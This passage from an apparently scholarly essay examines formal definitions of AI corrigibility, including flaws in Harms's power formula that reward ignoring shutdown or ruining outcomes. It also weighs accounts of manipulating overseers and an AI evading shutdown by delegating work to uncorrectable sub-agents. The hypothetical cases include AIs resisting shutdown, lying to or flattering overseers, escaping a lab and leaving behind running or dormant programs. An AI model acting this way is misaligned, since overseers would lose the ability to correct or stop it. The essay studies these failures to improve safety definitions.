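If the AI shuts down at once, the outcome is the same whatever the principal says, so her power is 0. If it waits and does as she asks, the main term is 1 and the subtracted term is ½, so her power is ½. The AI therefore waits, even if it is 99% sure that she wants it off, because the calculation uses $Q$ rather than what she probably wants. Before she speaks, it protects her ability to give the command and prepares to carry out whatever she might say, and it shuts down if she tells it to.

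This is the behaviour Harms wanted, but it leaves out an important part of the original problem, which concerned an AI that does useful work until someone stops it. This AI only makes preparations. For it to do useful work before it is stopped, the principal has to give at least two commands, one to start and one to stop.

### Many commands

A person's values can change between commands, so Harms gives her a separate set of values and a separate action at each time $t$. The simplest extension averages the score over all $T$ times:

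$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \text{empowerment}_t(\pi) \times \text{sim}_t(\pi).$$

Every moment counts equally, including those in the past. If the principal once told the AI to make paperclips, it will always have a reason to make them, even if she later says she has changed her mind. Harms isn't sure this is all bad. If the principal once told the AI to make the world good, a brain tumour that later changed her personality couldn't undo the instruction.

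Under this definition, the AI may also ignore a shutdown command. Suppose the principal will have ten chances to give a command, and on the first she tells the AI to shut down permanently. Obeying would serve her at that moment but leave her without an obedient AI on the nine later occasions. If the AI's help adds about the same amount of power each time, ignoring the order adds about nine times as much power as obeying it. Telling the AI that she won't want it later makes no difference, because the AI assumes her future self could want anything. For the same reason, it might refuse to use up resources that she could conceivably want one day.

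Harms's remedy is to make the AI focus on the present. It would weight each moment by how likely it is to be now, given the AI's clock, memory and other observations. An AI certain of the time would serve only the principal's present values, as expressed in her present command. He thinks this may go too far in the other direction, and that giving some weight to nearby moments might help.

A reader objected that an AI devoted to today's principal might modify itself so that tomorrow it still serves today's wishes. Harms replied that under his formula, the AI would do this only if the principal's command suggested she wanted it to. But he conceded that the command could suggest this by accident. If almost everyone in $Q$ who would say "make paperclips" cares about nothing except paperclips, the AI will treat a casual request for paperclips as a reason to ignore any later change of mind.

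### How the formula rewards ruin

The flaw that Harms published in 2025 is worse, and it appears even with a single command. An AI can raise the score by making the world terrible, because that lowers the subtracted term.

A small example is enough to show this. There are two value functions, each with probability ½. Each pays 1 for its own favourite outcome, 0 for the other's favourite and −1 for waste. The AI can bring about any outcome. It hears the person's command, which reveals one set of values, and it can also tell from other evidence which values she seems to hold. Compare two policies:

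- Honest obedience: deliver whatever the command asks for.
- The ruinous policy: obey if the command conflicts with the values she seems to hold, but lay waste to everything if they match.

| $v$ and $v'$ | Policy | Main term | Subtracted term | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Honest | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Same | Ruinous | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Different | Honest | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Different | Ruinous | 1 | −1 | 2 |

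Honest obedience scores 0.5 on average and the ruinous policy scores 1.0.

When $v$ and $v'$ are the same, the two terms cancel, so waste doesn't lower the AI's score. When they differ, the person's command in the main term conflicts with her apparent values, and the AI obeys the command. But in the subtracted term, the person's command and values always agree, so the AI raises its score by making her outcome as bad as it can. Real people mostly ask for what they want, so the policy with the higher score would ruin the world in normal use.

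In 2024, Harms expected the subtracted term to be fairly harmless because the AI can't tell which values $v$ will be used to judge the result. He overlooked that the AI can still pick an outcome that is bad according to nearly all values.

The ruinous policy needs some evidence of the person's values besides her command, since otherwise the AI can't tell whether the command matches them. The evidence doesn't have to be very good. If the AI guesses her values correctly with probability $q$, the policy scores $1.5q - 0.5$ in this example, which beats honest obedience once $q$ exceeds two thirds. An AI that guesses less accurately than that would obey people, while a more accurate one would destroy what they care about.

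### Attempts at repair

The obvious repair to Harms's definition is to drop the subtracted term and maximise the main term alone. Honest obedience then scores 1 and the ruinous policy 0. The change does no harm in the Alice example, because the subtracted term was 13.3 for every set of servants. That term was meant to make zero mean "no power", but empowerment already has a zero point because it compares the AI with a baseline policy.

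He also considers a more complicated version that mismatches the command and the apparent values in both terms. A reader of *0. CAST* suggests halving the subtracted term in the original formula instead, and believes this would stop the AI from ruining the universe. The next table applies all of these formulas to the same two policies and extends the example to ten equally likely value functions, each with its own favourite.

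| Formula | Honest, 2 values | Ruinous, 2 values | Honest, 10 values | Ruinous, 10 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Subtracted term halved | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.3 |
| Subtracted term mismatched too | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Subtracted term dropped | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

Halving the subtracted term works with two value functions but fails with ten. With more possible values, a random $v'$ is less likely to match $v$, so the ruinous policy loses less in the main term and still gains from the subtracted term.

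The more complicated version ranks honest obedience first in both cases, but Harms dislikes it because it keeps the minus sign and no longer expresses a clear idea of power. The minus sign can still reward spite. Suppose there are again two value functions, and the AI can also grant either person's wish in a way that is worth 1 to the person who asked and −1 to anyone with the other values. This spiteful service scores 1, compared with 0.5 for honest obedience, so the AI would grant requests in whichever way everyone else would hate most. Harms noticed this kind of incentive in the original formula in 2024 and wrote that it needed more thought.

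Dropping the term avoids both problems, but he has doubts about that too. If a command leaves it unclear what the principal wants, the AI will do what suits most of the values she might hold. Most goals are easier to reach with more power, so the AI might gather power for itself until she clarifies what she wants.

The last row of the table shows a further difficulty. The main term pairs each command with unrelated values, so it gives very little weight to the ordinary case in which a person asks for what she wants. With $n$ equally likely value functions, the ruinous policy scores $1 - 2/n$, which is 0.998 for $n = 1000$. An AI that never ruins anything scores 1. A perfect maximiser would still choose honest obedience, but training is never perfect, and a gap of 0.002 gives little protection against the worst possible outcome.

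Harms found the flaw by accident while working through a toy problem at a reader's request, and the formula had stood for 17 months when he published the correction. None of the researchers who read his work had noticed the flaw, though he says few people examined the mathematics closely. He decided to keep the formula only as a cautionary example.

He had always advised against using the formula in training, because it would take far too much computation to apply at scale and because he trusted people more than an equation to spot subtle misbehaviour in a concrete case. Even so, one of the training methods in Potham and Harms is to reward AIs in simulated environments according to a formal measure of corrigibility. They cite his 2024 work for that measure, which now needs to be replaced.

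### Whether a near miss is good enough

The argument for a single goal depends on training being able to produce an AI with that goal, or close to it, but not on the formula. Harms expects the first attempts to miss, but he hoped that a near miss would be recoverable. A mostly corrigible AI should help people find the ways in which it isn't corrigible, so its developers could move it step by step towards the target. He and others describe corrigibility as an "attractor basin", like a valley in which a ball rolls to the bottom. An AI that almost shares human values has no similar reason to help, because correcting it would change its values.

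In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Harms imagined an AI that is 99% corrigible and 1% devoted to paperclips. Escaping from the laboratory would serve the paperclip goal but go against the AI's corrigibility. Asked which would win, he said that nobody knows and that the plan is extremely dangerous. Suppose the AI adds up its two concerns with weights of 0.99 and 0.01, and helping its developers is worth 1 to the corrigible part. The AI then escapes if escaping is worth more than 99 to the paperclip part. That is unlikely for a weak system, but escape would easily be worth that much to an AI that could convert a planet into paperclips. The plan therefore requires developers to remove the last 1% before the AI becomes powerful.

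A month after recording that interview, Harms published doubts about the basin too. The idea of a basin depends on small changes to the AI producing small changes in how corrigible it is, which he now thinks may not always happen. An AI might behave almost perfectly but have a design that no series of small adjustments could make fully corrigible. Its developers would have to start again with a different design, which might fall outside the basin.

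He also expects developers to fix every fault they can see long before the system is free of faults. A mechanic who has stopped an engine's grinding noise can drive the car to check whether the problem is gone, but the developers of a very powerful AI can't safely run an equivalent test. Without a good theory of how such systems work, their fixes may only make the system look safer.

Some readers think he has conceded too much. One replied that developers who make a large change just have to be careful to land in the basin again, and that they may not need large changes if they only want an AI capable enough to do useful research. The same reader worries more about flattery, which may earn slightly higher rewards in training than corrigible behaviour. A reviewer of *0. CAST* argues that the vanishing signs of trouble are a problem for current training methods in general, and that the advantage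 is still worth having even if it is weaker than the basin metaphor suggests.

There is hardly any evidence to settle this. Harms told 80,000 Hours that basically nobody had done empirical work on corrigibility as he understands it. He suggested starting with a benchmark of short scenarios that test whether an AI behaves corrigibly, which he thought a single researcher could build. Potham and Harms propose training models of increasing size, from 7 billion to over 70 billion parameters, to see whether they stay corrigible as they become more capable. They would also instruct a model to be helpful, harmless and honest towards other people, then give it new orders that conflict with those instructions and see which it follows.

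### Who gets the power

An agent that met this definition would pose a different danger, because neither the formula nor the single goal gives any weight to Queen Alice's subjects. If she ordered a village burned down, servants who obeyed exactly would still give her more power than careless ones. In one of Potham and Harms's labelled examples for teaching models corrigible behaviour, the principal asks for a pamphlet claiming that the Holocaust is a fiction, and the agent refuses and offers accurate history instead. They label this a failure because the agent is pursuing something other than its principal's power.

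The principal can be someone other than the user. Harms told 80,000 Hours that a company could make itself the principal and instruct its AI to serve customers on its behalf. If a customer asked for help with a biological weapon, the AI would refuse, since the weapon might kill the people the AI works for. This protects the public from customers who would misuse the AI, but it doesn't protect anyone from the company itself.

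Potham and Harms call for certified principals, audits, legal liability, and technical limits that block certain harmful actions whatever the principal commands. The technical limits are hard to reconcile with the rest of their proposal. If the AI itself enforces a limit against its principal's wishes, it has a second goal, and the argument for giving it only one goal counts against that. The limit would have to come from outside the AI, through something the principal can't order the AI to remove.

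The same reviewer of *0. CAST* agrees that mixing corrigibility with other top-level goals is unsafe, but worries that corrigible AI would concentrate power excessively. If alignment turns out not to be too hard and many groups have powerful AI, the reviewer can imagine AIs trained on a written set of principles leading to a better world. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* is more optimistic, requiring only that competent, non-villainous people run most of the leading companies and agree to share power. Harms doubts that this is enough. He believes giving a corrigible superintelligence to most people would end in disaster, so a wise and benevolent body would have to control it. Since he thinks that is probably impossible to arrange, he would rather the world stopped developing such systems until it knows how to choose the people in charge.

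## What counts as manipulating the person who gives the correction

An AI that obeys every instruction can still be in charge if it decides what the instructions will be. Any definition of control that relies on instructions must therefore specify which influences on the person giving them are illegitimate. It can't forbid all influence, because a person who learns nothing from the AI has little idea what to correct. Researchers have tried to identify illegitimate influence by its result, how much it changes the person's values, the causal path it takes, and what the AI intended.

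### Judging influence by its result

Vigilance requires the human to ask for shutdown whenever continuing is worse in expectation. It therefore forbids influence only when that influence prevents a shutdown she should have requested. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that this permits other manipulation. An AI that meets all their conditions may still manipulate a person's mood, her preferences, or her instructions about anything except shutdown, as long as it does enough good to compensate.

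In one of their examples, an AI cures cancer but also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. Suppose the cure is worth 100 to its overseer, and losing control over the computing power reduces that value by 20. Letting the AI continue is then worth 80 and stopping it is worth 0, so she has no reason to press the button and counts as vigilant. An AI that cured cancer honestly would have been worth 100 to her, but vigilance only requires her to compare letting this AI continue with stopping it. An AI that is better at its job can therefore manipulate people more before its overseer has a reason to stop it.

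Their other example is an AI that manipulates someone into being vigilant. An overseer who never looks at her AI's logs might start checking them every hour if the AI invented stories about narrow escapes. Suppose the worry lowers her utility by 5, and the AI has already done work that adds 10, which she would keep after a shutdown. Shutting the AI down leaves her with a utility of 5, so the AI is cautious. If it also obeys her, it is shutdown instructable, even though it made her vigilant by lying to her.

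Unnecessary shutdown requests don't violate vigilance either, so an AI is allowed to frighten people into making them. It has a motive to do this if, like Harms's paperclip maker, it can score higher by shutting down than by doing its task.

Vigilance may still be enough if the only aim is to stop an AI from evading shutdown, but the first example gives a reason for doubt. The computing power could make the AI harder to oversee at the next decision, and a condition applied to one decision at a time would reveal this only once the overseer's ability to ask for shutdown had been harmed.

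### Judging influence by how far it moves her values

Harms's formula for corrigibility includes a similarity factor because his measure of power doesn't register changes in the principal's real values. Without the factor, an AI would brainwash her whenever that increased her power. One version he suggests is

$$\text{sim}(\pi) = e^{-D}, \qquad D = \sum_v P(v \mid \pi)\,\ln\frac{P(v \mid \pi)}{P(v \mid \pi_0)}.$$

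$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares her likely values under the AI's policy $\pi$ with those under inaction, $\pi_0$. Harms also used the factor to define manipulation itself:

$$\text{manipulation}(\pi) = \frac{1 + \max(0, -\text{empowerment}(\pi))}{\text{sim}(\pi)} - 1.$$

An AI that neither disempowers its principal nor changes her values scores 0.

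An example in which the principal has two possible sets of values is enough to show what goes wrong. The table gives the probability that she ends up with the first set.

| What the AI does | If the AI does nothing | Under the AI's policy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches her philosophy at her request | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Teaches her, then makes her forget | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Protects her from a propagandist | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.17 |
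| Leaves her to the propagandist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The philosophy lessons lower the factor to 0.6, so the AI considers them worthwhile only if they raise the principal's power by at least two thirds. Brainwashing that moved her values equally far would also lower the factor to 0.6. Making her forget what she learned brings it back to 1. When Harms published the formula, he warned that it might lead an AI to brainwash its principal out of anything she had learned from the AI.

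A reader pointed out that the AI couldn't defend her against other manipulators, even if she asked it to. Harms agreed and thought the problem went further. The AI couldn't let her protect herself with general tools, such as a fortress, and in the extreme it might manipulate her on behalf of the people it had kept out. A similar problem arises over long periods. If an AI did nothing for years, its owners would presumably replace it with one that worked, and the replacement might change their values. The real AI would then have a reason to copy those changes.

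He replies by shortening the period of comparison. He imagines an AI that tosses a quantum coin every minute and, with probability $1/10^{30}$, freezes for that minute. The baseline is what the principal would value if the AI had just frozen, which is roughly what she values now. Under this baseline, the AI could build her a fortress on request, because a minute's inactivity would leave the fortress standing and her values much the same.

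This deals with the propagandist, but it barely penalizes slow manipulation. Suppose an AI raises the probability that she holds some view from 0.5 to 0.9 by adding 0.001 a minute for 400 minutes. Each minute differs so little from a frozen one that its similarity factor is above 0.99999, and the product of all 400 factors is still 0.999. Measured as a single change, the same shift would give a factor of 0.69.

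The factor also accounts only for changes in values. A chatbot can lie about what its user will lose by leaving without changing what she cares about. Its factor then stays at 1, and any penalty has to come from the power term.

One reader suggested that each instruction should permit the AI a limited amount of influence over its principal. A request for philosophy lessons would permit about as much influence as such lessons ordinarily have, and the AI would avoid unusually persuasive ways of teaching. Harms liked the idea but worried that an AI could use the permitted influence badly, for example by taking a propagandist's money to steer its principal towards the propagandist's views.

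Separating healthy changes of mind from unhealthy ones also seems to require the understanding of human values that corrigibility was supposed to make unnecessary. Harms answers that nobody has to supply an account of human values in advance, but he admits that the AI would have to develop at least a rough one. He would start with uncontroversial examples. Developers would try to list every form of manipulation possible in a small set of familiar tasks, and train the AI to be passive outside those tasks.

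### Judging influence by its causal path

A third approach leaves the person's values alone and looks at how the AI earns its reward. Everitt and colleagues ask whether an AI gains anything by changing a particular variable $X$, such as a user's opinions. Write $R$ for the AI's own objective and $R_{X_d}$ for what it would score if $X$ took the value it would have had under another decision $d$, with everything else following from what the AI really did. The AI has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for some $d$ and for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

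$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[R_{X_d} \mid pa^D] \neq \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[R \mid pa^D],$$

where $pa^D$ is what the AI can observe when it decides. They prove that the causal diagram alone shows whether such an incentive is possible: there must be a path of arrows from the AI's decision through $X$ to its objective.

In their post-recommending system, such a path runs through the user's opinions. With invented numbers:

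| Post | Clicks if her opinions stayed the same | Clicks given the post's effect on her opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 5 | 5 |
| Inflammatory | 4 | 9 |

A system that maximises clicks picks the inflammatory post, which earns 9 clicks. That post would have earned only 4 if the user's opinions had stayed as the calm post would have left them, so the system has an incentive to change her opinions. Everitt and colleagues would instead reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from her original opinions. It would then choose the calm post, which has 5 predicted clicks, over the inflammatory post, which has 4.

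*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises this into a method for protecting a "delicate state", a part of the world that the AI shouldn't use as a tool. The designers pick a baseline action $\bar d$ and score each candidate action $d$ in simulation, counting only its effects along permitted causal paths. For the recommender, that means maximising $\mathbb{E}[R(d, X_{\bar d})]$, the expected clicks on a post if the user's opinions were those the baseline action would have produced.

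Removing the incentive to change a user's opinions doesn't prevent the system from changing them. If the inflammatory post would get 6 clicks from the user's original opinions, the redesigned system picks it because 6 is more than 5, and her opinions change. The system has no incentive either to cause that change or to avoid it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions of incentives don't cover side effects, even one that every optimal policy produces.

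The same gap appears when the delicate state is the principal's request. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which AIs trained to be indifferent to the shutdown request manipulate their operator anyway, because doing so raises their score even with the request held fixed. The operator's expected utility is −¼, worse than shutdown. They also note that an indifferent AI has no incentive either to mislead her about whether to shut it down or to correct her if she is mistaken.

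The test can also flag an AI that influences people honestly. If a hospital rewards an AI for patients' recovery, the AI has an instrumental control incentive on whether they take their medicine. This is true whether it explains the drug honestly or lies about the side effects, since both work through the patient's decision. Separating the two cases would require a diagram with different paths for true and false beliefs.

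### Judging influence by intent

Soares and colleagues wrote that a corrigible AI must not *attempt* to manipulate its programmers, and an attempt requires an intention. Carey and Everitt think that formalising corrigibility directly would probably require a formal account of intent, such as the one Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed in 2018. Farquhar and colleagues draw on the same work when they say their method produces an agent that doesn't intend to use the delicate state.

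The basic counterfactual test is whether the AI would have acted differently if the action hadn't had this effect. Everitt and colleagues describe an earlier version, from 2015, that checks whether deleting a variable from the causal diagram changes the agent's best choice. They consider it not properly formalised, but more refined than their own definitions of incentives because it picks out only the variables that determine what the agent does.

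The recommender that counts all clicks shows the difference between having an incentive to change a user's opinions and intending to change them. With the numbers in the table, it posts the inflammatory item, but it would choose the calm one if the inflammatory item didn't affect her opinions. By the counterfactual test, it intends the change. Now suppose the inflammatory item would get 6 clicks if her opinions stayed the same and 11 if it changed them. The system still has an incentive to change them, because it gains 5 clicks, but it doesn't intend to, because it would have chosen the item anyway.

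Defining manipulation by intent handles the cancer example better than defining it by vigilance. An AI that flatters its overseers to get more computing power is manipulating them, even if it also cures cancer. But an AI that teaches someone philosophy at her request isn't necessarily manipulating her, however much her views change.

A definition of manipulation has to consider the means of influence as well as the intent, since a doctor who explains a diagnosis hopes to change what the patient does but isn't manipulating them. Deception is the easiest means to define, roughly as intentionally causing a false belief. Pressure, flattery and the selective use of true facts are harder to define.

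Intent can also be missing in the cases people most want a definition to cover. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on conversation length, and training reinforces phrases that make lonely users feel guilty about leaving. The chatbot may then use those phrases out of something like habit, with no plan that depends on their effect. It would keep using them even if they stopped working, until someone retrained it. The chatbot fails the test for intent, but its users still stay when they should leave. A definition based on vigilance easily covers this case.

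Each account also requires an evaluator to find out something different:

| Account | What an evaluator has to know |
|---|---|
| Result | How well off the person is with the AI running and with it stopped |
| Drift | Her values, and what they would have been without the AI's influence |
| Causal path | The AI's objective and the causal diagram |
| Intent | What the AI would have done if its action had not affected her |

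Carey and Everitt prefer a definition based on behaviour because it is easier to test, without access to the AI's internals or the assumption that the AI maximises a utility function. This helps with obedience, but less with vigilance, which depends on the person's true utility. Evaluators can also test for intent through behaviour. They can tell an AI that its overseer's decision no longer matters and see whether it stops flattering her, though the result is weak evidence if the AI doesn't believe them.

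For a safety requirement, it seems better to start with the effect on the person than with the AI's intent, because a person who can't bring herself to correct the AI has lost control whether or not anyone intended it. Intent matters more for predicting what an AI will do next. An AI that flatters by habit may have no effect on a user who ignores flattery, while one that wants her to stay will try something else.

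### How well people resist persuasion

Requiring people to be vigilant with probability one is demanding, and recent experiments suggest how demanding. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

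| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. After 43 of them were coached on the AI that had beaten them, it still led by 4.1 points. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the various human persuaders. In a separate experiment, participants could donate some of a real £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

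The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. It normally sent 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Under the limits, it made about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor judges of honesty. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

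That last result is the most troubling for vigilance, because an overseer can't rely on a feeling that something is wrong. Limiting how much an AI may say to her as a precaution has a drawback, because she needs information to know when to press the button, and participants also felt they learned less from the slower AI.

Hackenburg and colleagues list the people who audit AI among those a misaligned system might persuade, but they didn't test auditors. Their participants were survey volunteers discussing politics with a stranger, and they hadn't been told to protect a shutdown control. Among 2,782 people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. An evaluator measuring drift would therefore get very different results on the day and months later, but a temporary effect may be enough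 if it causes one wrong shutdown decision.

### How well people oversee AI without being misled

Overseers can fail even when the AI isn't trying to persuade them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised AI agents whose code sometimes contained silent defects, which cause no obvious failure. They ran tests and inspected outputs but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

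The study is small and covers only software work, but it separates three things a developer could easily confuse: how well people think they are overseeing an agent, how much checking they do, and whether the checking works. A log of tests and approvals records only how much checking people did.

Carey and Everitt's definition treats the participants' two mistakes differently. A participant who misreads a test result that should have made her stop the agent isn't vigilant, because she had the information and let it continue. But a participant who never runs the right test lacks that information, so she counts as vigilant even when she approves the defect, as long as the agent's work is good on average given what she has seen.

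## Whether a correction reaches the AI's successors and sub-agents

An overseer can ask for shutdown at the right moment and still not stop the work if another system has already taken it over. Suppose the chatbot, before its user mentions stopping, sets up a second program that writes to her from a different account and has no stop button. When she asks the chatbot to stop, it shuts down at once and never restarts, but the second program keeps sending her messages.

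If these messages count as the conversation continuing, and the payoffs are the same as in the chatbot model, this chatbot averages 0 when there is no manipulation and there are equal numbers of both kinds of user. A chatbot that ignores every request has the same average, even though this chatbot obeys every request it gets.

### The delegating chatbot under each definition

Carey and Everitt cover this case by defining the shutdown event to include the shutdown of any sub-agents. An intervention that makes the human request shutdown leaves the second program running, so $P(S = 0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H = 0))$ is 0 and the chatbot fails the obedience condition.

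The result depends entirely on that stipulation. If an evaluator records $S = 0$ as soon as the first program exits, the chatbot passes all three tests. It counts as obedient because the first program stopped. Vigilance holds because stopping that program makes no difference to the user, so she never has a reason to ask for it. Caution requires her average utility after this "shutdown" to be at least zero, and it is $\frac12 - \frac12 = 0$.

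If only one user in four is better off with the messages, the average after "shutdown" falls to $-\frac12$ and caution fails. So caution gives some protection against a badly chosen $S$, because it measures how the user is doing, including any harm from the second program. It gives no protection if the second program does enough good for other users.

Carey and Everitt's version of non-obstruction has the same weakness, because it compares the AI with a forced shutdown and so depends on how shutdown is defined. Turner's original test avoids this problem by comparing the AI with never having switched it on. A user who wants to be left alone gets −1 with this chatbot and would have had 0 if she had never switched it on, so the chatbot obstructs her under any definition of shutdown.

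Turner's later measure, the mutual information between a person's policy and the AI's later policy, doesn't detect a second program that the user's correction doesn't reach. If the user can set the first program to run or stop, the score is 1 bit. Counting the second program as part of the AI doesn't change the score, because that program's policy is the same whatever she does. To detect the problem, an evaluator would have to score each program separately, and the second would get 0.

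Harms's measure of power depends on the part of the world it covers, which he calls the domain. If the domain is the state of the first program, the case matches his test with a single shutdown command and two opposite sets of values, and the user's power is again $1 - \frac12 = \frac12$. If the domain is whether she gets messages, they arrive whatever she says, and her power is $\frac12 - \frac12 = 0$. Dropping the flawed subtracted term leaves 1 and $\frac12$, so the repaired formula also gives her less power over the messages. Heitzig and Potham's measure similarly gives her 1 bit if its list of goals concerns the first program and 0 bits if it concerns the messages.

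| Definition or measure | Looking only at the first program | Looking at everything that messages her |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown instructability | passes | fails obedience |
| Non-obstruction, Carey and Everitt's version | passes | fails |
| Turner's policy measure | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Harms's power | 1/2 | 0 |
| Heitzig and Potham's power | 1 bit | 0 bits |

(The non-obstruction row covers all vigilance-preserving changes in what she wants.)

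### What has to stop

Carey and Everitt point out that shutting down an AI is useless if it has outsourced its work. Ideally, they say, the AI should stop influencing the world and responsibly return control.

An AI can't literally cease its influence. The user remembers what the chatbot told her, and a power line that an AI rerouted stays rerouted. Undoing everything might do more damage than leaving things alone. A workable definition probably has to separate effects that merely persist from processes that keep pursuing the task. One rough test is to block them and see whether anything adapts. If the user blocks the second account, an email that the chatbot scheduled last week fails to arrive, whereas a sub-agent that is still pursuing the task opens a third account.

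This test still leaves difficult cases. The chatbot might pay a freelancer to keep writing to her. He adapts, but he is a person whom nobody built, and he may not know that an AI hired him. The chatbot might also leave behind a program that stays inactive for a week and then starts running. An evaluator who checks on the first day will find everything off, so the definition needs to state how long everything must stay off.

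The two halves of Carey and Everitt's suggestion can also conflict. An AI that runs a power grid has to keep influencing the grid while it hands over control. Suppose that cutting it off at once causes blackouts that do 20 units of harm, while an hour's handover does 1 unit if the AI is working properly and 200 if it is faulty or hostile. If the probability of a fault is $q$, the handover does $1 + 199q$ units of harm on average. This exceeds 20 once $q$ is above about 0.095, so operators who see more than roughly a one-in-ten chance of a fault should cut the AI off immediately. They need a command for each option, and the AI shouldn't choose between them, since a faulty AI would presumably choose the handover.

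The definition of "shutdown" also affects whether the AI counts as cautious. Suppose its past work is worth 5 to the public. If "shutdown" means the orderly handover, the public ends up with $5 - 1 = 4$ and the AI passes. If it means the immediate cut, the public ends up with $5 - 20 = -15$ and the AI fails. A developer could therefore make an indispensable system pass by defining shutdown as the orderly handover, which assumes that the AI cooperates.

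On the problem of outsourced work, Carey and Everitt cite Laurent Orseau's *The multi-slot framework* (2014), a formal model of multiple AIs that can be copied. Apart from the 2015 paper that noted the importance of defining shutdown, the only attempt at a definition they cite is *Death and suicide in universal artificial intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016). Even an exact definition of one agent's death can't settle the delegation case by itself, because in that case the first chatbot really is dead.

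Suppose an AI has 100 helpers, and each stops when told to with probability 0.999, independently of the others. All of them stop only about 90% of the time, and this assumes somebody knows about all 100. Detecting whether they have all stopped is a separate problem, because an evaluator who watches only the original program sees it exit cleanly whether or not it has delegated anything. To establish that $S = 0$, the evaluator needs a record that the AI cannot edit. It must cover what the AI did beforehand, such as the programs it launched, the accounts it opened and the payments it made.

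### Whether correctable sub-agents come for free

Soares and colleagues (2015) required that any agents a corrigible AI creates also be corrigible. *Simplifying Corrigibility* (2024), an essay that tries to reduce the concept to a minimum, drops this requirement. It defines corrigibility by only one of the 2015 requirements, that the AI doesn't try to prevent its own shutdown.

The essay's reason is that a lack of resistance to shutdown is "anti-natural", meaning that a ranking of final outcomes can't straightforwardly express it. According to the essay, avoiding incorrigible sub-agents doesn't have this problem, because developers can make it part of the AI's goal. The essay agrees that creating such an agent could be disastrous, but compares it to steering a huge asteroid into the Earth or starting a nuclear war, which nobody would call failures of corrigibility. It classes all three as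 failures of safe exploration, and proposes changing the AI's goal to favour low-impact, reversible outcomes in general. It acknowledges that nobody has a ready-made solution.

In the comments, the author put manipulation in the same category, and a reader asked how anyone could tell from the physical universe in 100 years whether an AI had manipulated him in 2032. The author conceded that the tools for low-impact action don't exist yet, but hoped they would need to work only until people had moved from a corrigible AI to a fully aligned one. The author later added that a ranking could consider the whole history that led to an outcome, though nobody knows how to specify every kind of manipulation a superintelligent AI might think of.

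The essay's argument fits sub-agents better than it fits manipulation, because a sub-agent that is still running is part of the final state, and a ranking of outcomes can count it. But if a sub-agent finished the job against the principal's wishes and then deleted itself, it is much harder to detect from the final state.

A bigger difficulty is that the second chatbot, unlike an asteroid, is a small program on a rented server, so a penalty on large effects would barely apply to it. A penalty on irreversible effects might apply, but that depends on who must be able to reverse them. If it is enough that the delegating chatbot could delete the program, that chatbot incurs no penalty until it shuts down, and by then nobody can delete the program. If the principal must be able to delete it, the penalty already contains the requirement that the essay removed from corrigibility.

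Harms takes the opposite approach and expects the separate requirements to follow from one goal. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a discussion with Jeremy Gillen, he says that openness to shutdown emerges in corrigible systems, but that a system can be open to shutdown without being corrigible. He makes a similar case for sub-agents with a story about an AI whose principal tells it to build a computer-chip factory and to copy itself to speed up the work. The AI hesitates, checks several times that the principal understands the risk, and then tests every copy to make sure it is corrigible to the principal. It needs no special rule about copies, because an uncorrectable copy would take away some of the principal's power.

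*Simplifying Corrigibility* also expects most of the other desirable properties to arise without special effort, provided that the AI doesn't resist modification and wants roughly what people want, because such an AI would try to add those properties to itself. The remaining disagreement is about whether they come from the goal of empowering the principal, as Harms holds, or from an ordinary goal that is approximately right, as the essay holds.

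They also use "anti-natural" differently. The reader who asked about manipulation applies it to goals that require ways of thinking that selection for intelligence works against. By that standard, caring whether sub-agents are correctable is probably anti-natural, because a helper that nobody can interrupt is useful for almost any task.

Harms's story seems right about an AI that cares how much power its principal has over what happens. It wouldn't hold for an AI that cares only about staying correctable itself, because that AI could delegate everything to an uncorrectable helper and still be perfectly corrigible by its own standard. The by-product also may not survive repeated copying. If each generation passes on its corrigibility with probability 0.99, and nothing restores it once lost, only about 61% of lines are still corrigible after 50 generations.

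So the essay may well be right that researchers should work on the two problems separately, but a definition of control has to cover both, or the delegating chatbot satisfies it. Condition (b) of Carey and Everitt's Theorem 10 is that the AI's decision determines whether it shuts down, which likewise excludes an AI that has already handed its task to something it can't stop.

### When the successor serves the principal better

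Delegation can also increase control. Suppose an old assistant carries out its user's choice between two options 80% of the time, a newer one does so 95% of the time, and each otherwise does the opposite. With the same two sets of values as before, applied to these options, the user's control under Harms's measure is 0.3 with the old assistant, 0.45 with the new one, and 0 with neither running, so she has the most control if the old assistant hands over its work to the new one and stops.

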